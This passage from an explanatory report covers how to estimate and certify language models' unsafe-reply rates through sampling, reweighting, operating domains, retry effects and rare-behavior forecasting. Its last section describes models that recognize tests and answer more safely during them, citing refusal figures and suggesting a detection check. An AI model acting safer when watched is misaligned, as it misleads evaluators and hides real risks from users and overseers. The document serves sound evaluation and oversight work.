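A developer can weaken the objection by drawing probes at random from recent traffic. A new model has no traffic yet, so the developer must use requests sent to its predecessor or collected in a small trial. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that data from a trial can reduce the mismatch between probes and real traffic but doesn't account for changes over time.

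Stratified sampling makes better use of a given number of probes by taking a chosen number from each category. In the example with 1 percent borderline requests, a simple random sample of 3,000 contains only about 30 of them, and the estimated overall failure rate has a standard error of 0.045 percentage points. If the tester instead takes 540 borderline and 2,460 ordinary requests and weights the two failure rates by each category's share of the traffic, the standard error falls to 0.022 points. Simple random sampling would need about 12,000 requests to reach the same precision.

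Showing that the rate of unsafe replies is below 0.1 percent still takes a larger test. Even if the model gave no unsafe replies to the 2,460 ordinary requests, its true rate on such requests could be as high as 0.12 percent.

If the mix of requests changes later, the tester can reweight the old results instead of running a new test. For example, if the model fails on 5 percent of borderline requests and 0.01 percent of the rest, a borderline share of 3 percent gives an overall failure rate of 0.16 percent. But reweighting assumes that the failure rate within each category stays the same. If users also find better ways to phrase borderline requests, and the failure rate on them doubles to 10 percent, the overall rate is 0.31 percent. Reweighting also can't correct for kinds of requests that the test left out.

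A certificate can also limit its claim to a stated operating domain, the conditions under which it applies. For example, the domain could be customer-service questions in English, with fixed standing instructions and at most 1.5 percent borderline requests. The certificate should also specify whether reasoning is on, since that setting hid a 30-point shift in Kaplan's study. The developer then has to check that real use stays within the domain.

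A filter can help keep requests within the certified domain. If 3 percent of requests are borderline and the filter blocks 90 percent of those, unsafe replies fall from 0.16 to about 0.025 percent of all requests. The certificate then covers the model and the filter together, and is void if someone removes the filter.

Certifying each category separately avoids the problem of a changing mix. If the failure rate is below 0.1 percent in every category, it is below 0.1 percent for any mix of them. In the example, the model would fail the test for borderline requests, so the developer would know what to fix.

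The drawback is that running the zero-failure test on each of the 12 hazard categories in AILuminate would take 12 × 2,995 = 35,940 replies. A model with a true failure rate of 0.01 percent in every category would pass all 12 tests only about 3 percent of the time. Some categories also need more careful judging. In Messing's data, the leftover variance in the judges' labels was about 33 times as large for sex crimes as for specialized advice.

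### Average rates and worst cases

A behavior rate is an average-case claim because it measures how often the model fails over a stated mix of requests. A worst-case claim is that no request of a certain kind can make the model fail, or that none can make it fail more than a stated share of the time. Random sampling is a good way to estimate the average but a poor way to find the worst request, which may be one in a million.

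Attackers search for a request that draws an unsafe reply, so testers have to search for one too. A single success disproves the claim that no such request exists, but a failed search shows only that those testers didn't find one with the time and methods they had. If skilled testers break a model in 30 of 100 attempts, that doesn't mean that 30 percent of users' requests will draw unsafe replies.

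NIST's ARIA program separates three kinds of evidence, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, red-teaming looks for failures under attack or misuse, and field testing examines the system in realistic use. NIST's report on the program's pilot lists robustness across a wider range of contexts and the treatment of measurement uncertainty among the methods still under development.

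### Retries and large-scale use

A user who can retry doesn't need a request that always works. If a request has a probability p of drawing an unsafe reply, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For a borderline request with a 5 percent failure rate, this is 40 percent after 10 attempts and 92 percent after 50.

The average rate doesn't show how much retrying raises the chance of a failure. Suppose one model always fails on 1 percent of requests and never on the rest, while another has a 1 percent chance of failing each time it answers any request. Both have a behavior rate of 1 percent. If users try every request 100 times, the first model fails on 1 percent of the requests, while the second fails at least once on 63 percent. A certificate meant to cover users who retry therefore needs repeated replies to each probe.

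When a model is used at large scale, even a low failure rate produces many failures. With a million requests a day, the model in the earlier example would give about 600 unsafe replies a day at the original mix and 1,600 after the shift. Jones and colleagues point out that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of requests, while deployed models receive billions a day. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means about 1,000 failures daily.

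Jones and colleagues try to forecast such failures from a small test. They estimate the probability p that each request produces the harmful output, even when p is tiny, and examine how the highest values of p grow as the number of requests increases. They found that −log p for the riskiest request tends to shrink by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in requests.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.1 percent chance of drawing a harmful reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 percent chance. Between the two, −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 has about a 5 percent chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about a 13 percent chance.

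The method fits this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Jones and colleagues used tests of 900 requests to forecast misuse risks for 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Most of their experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful statement or keyword, which is easier to compute than the probability of a useful harmful answer. The forecasts also assume that test and real requests come from the same population, so they account for the larger number of real requests but not for differences in the kinds of requests.

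*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the small probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a single request. Researchers alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect replies from the altered version, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times more likely from the altered version counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no failures 95 percent of the time.

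### When a model recognizes a test

Even probes with the right mix of topics may not represent real use if the model can recognize a test. Unlike the diameter of a steel shaft, a model's reply can depend on signs of a test in the prompt, such as a contrived scenario or an obviously fictional company. The closest industrial precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

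The resulting error can be large. Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of probes as tests and always answers those safely, but replies unsafely to 0.5 percent of all other prompts. The test would give a failure rate of 0.1 percent, one-fifth of the 0.5 percent rate in use.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) provides some evidence that a model refuses more often when its reasoning mentions an evaluation. Researchers removed a sentence in which a model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation, and had the model continue from that point. When the removed sentence was about a capability test, the model refused 54.0 percent of the time if its new reasoning mentioned an evaluation again, and 32.9 percent of the time if it didn't. When the removed sentence was about a safety test, the figures were 76.3 and 67.2 percent.

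The link between mentioning a test and refusing is only a correlation, and the researchers don't base their main claims on it. An alarming request could make both more likely. Removing the sentence that mentioned a test changed the overall refusal rate by about 1 point or less. However, the model mentioned a test again in more than 60 percent of those cases, which could hide much of the sentence's effect.

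For a model already in use, a developer can check for this problem with a variation on the null test. The developer takes a random sample of real requests, sends them through the test setup to the same version of the model, and has one judge label the original and new replies without knowing which is which. The setup has to reproduce everything the model originally received, including earlier messages, files and tools. If the new replies are safer by more than chance would explain, the model may be responding to signs of a test, or the setup may differ from real use in some other way. Developers can't run this check before a model's first release, and it would miss a model that treats many real requests as tests too.
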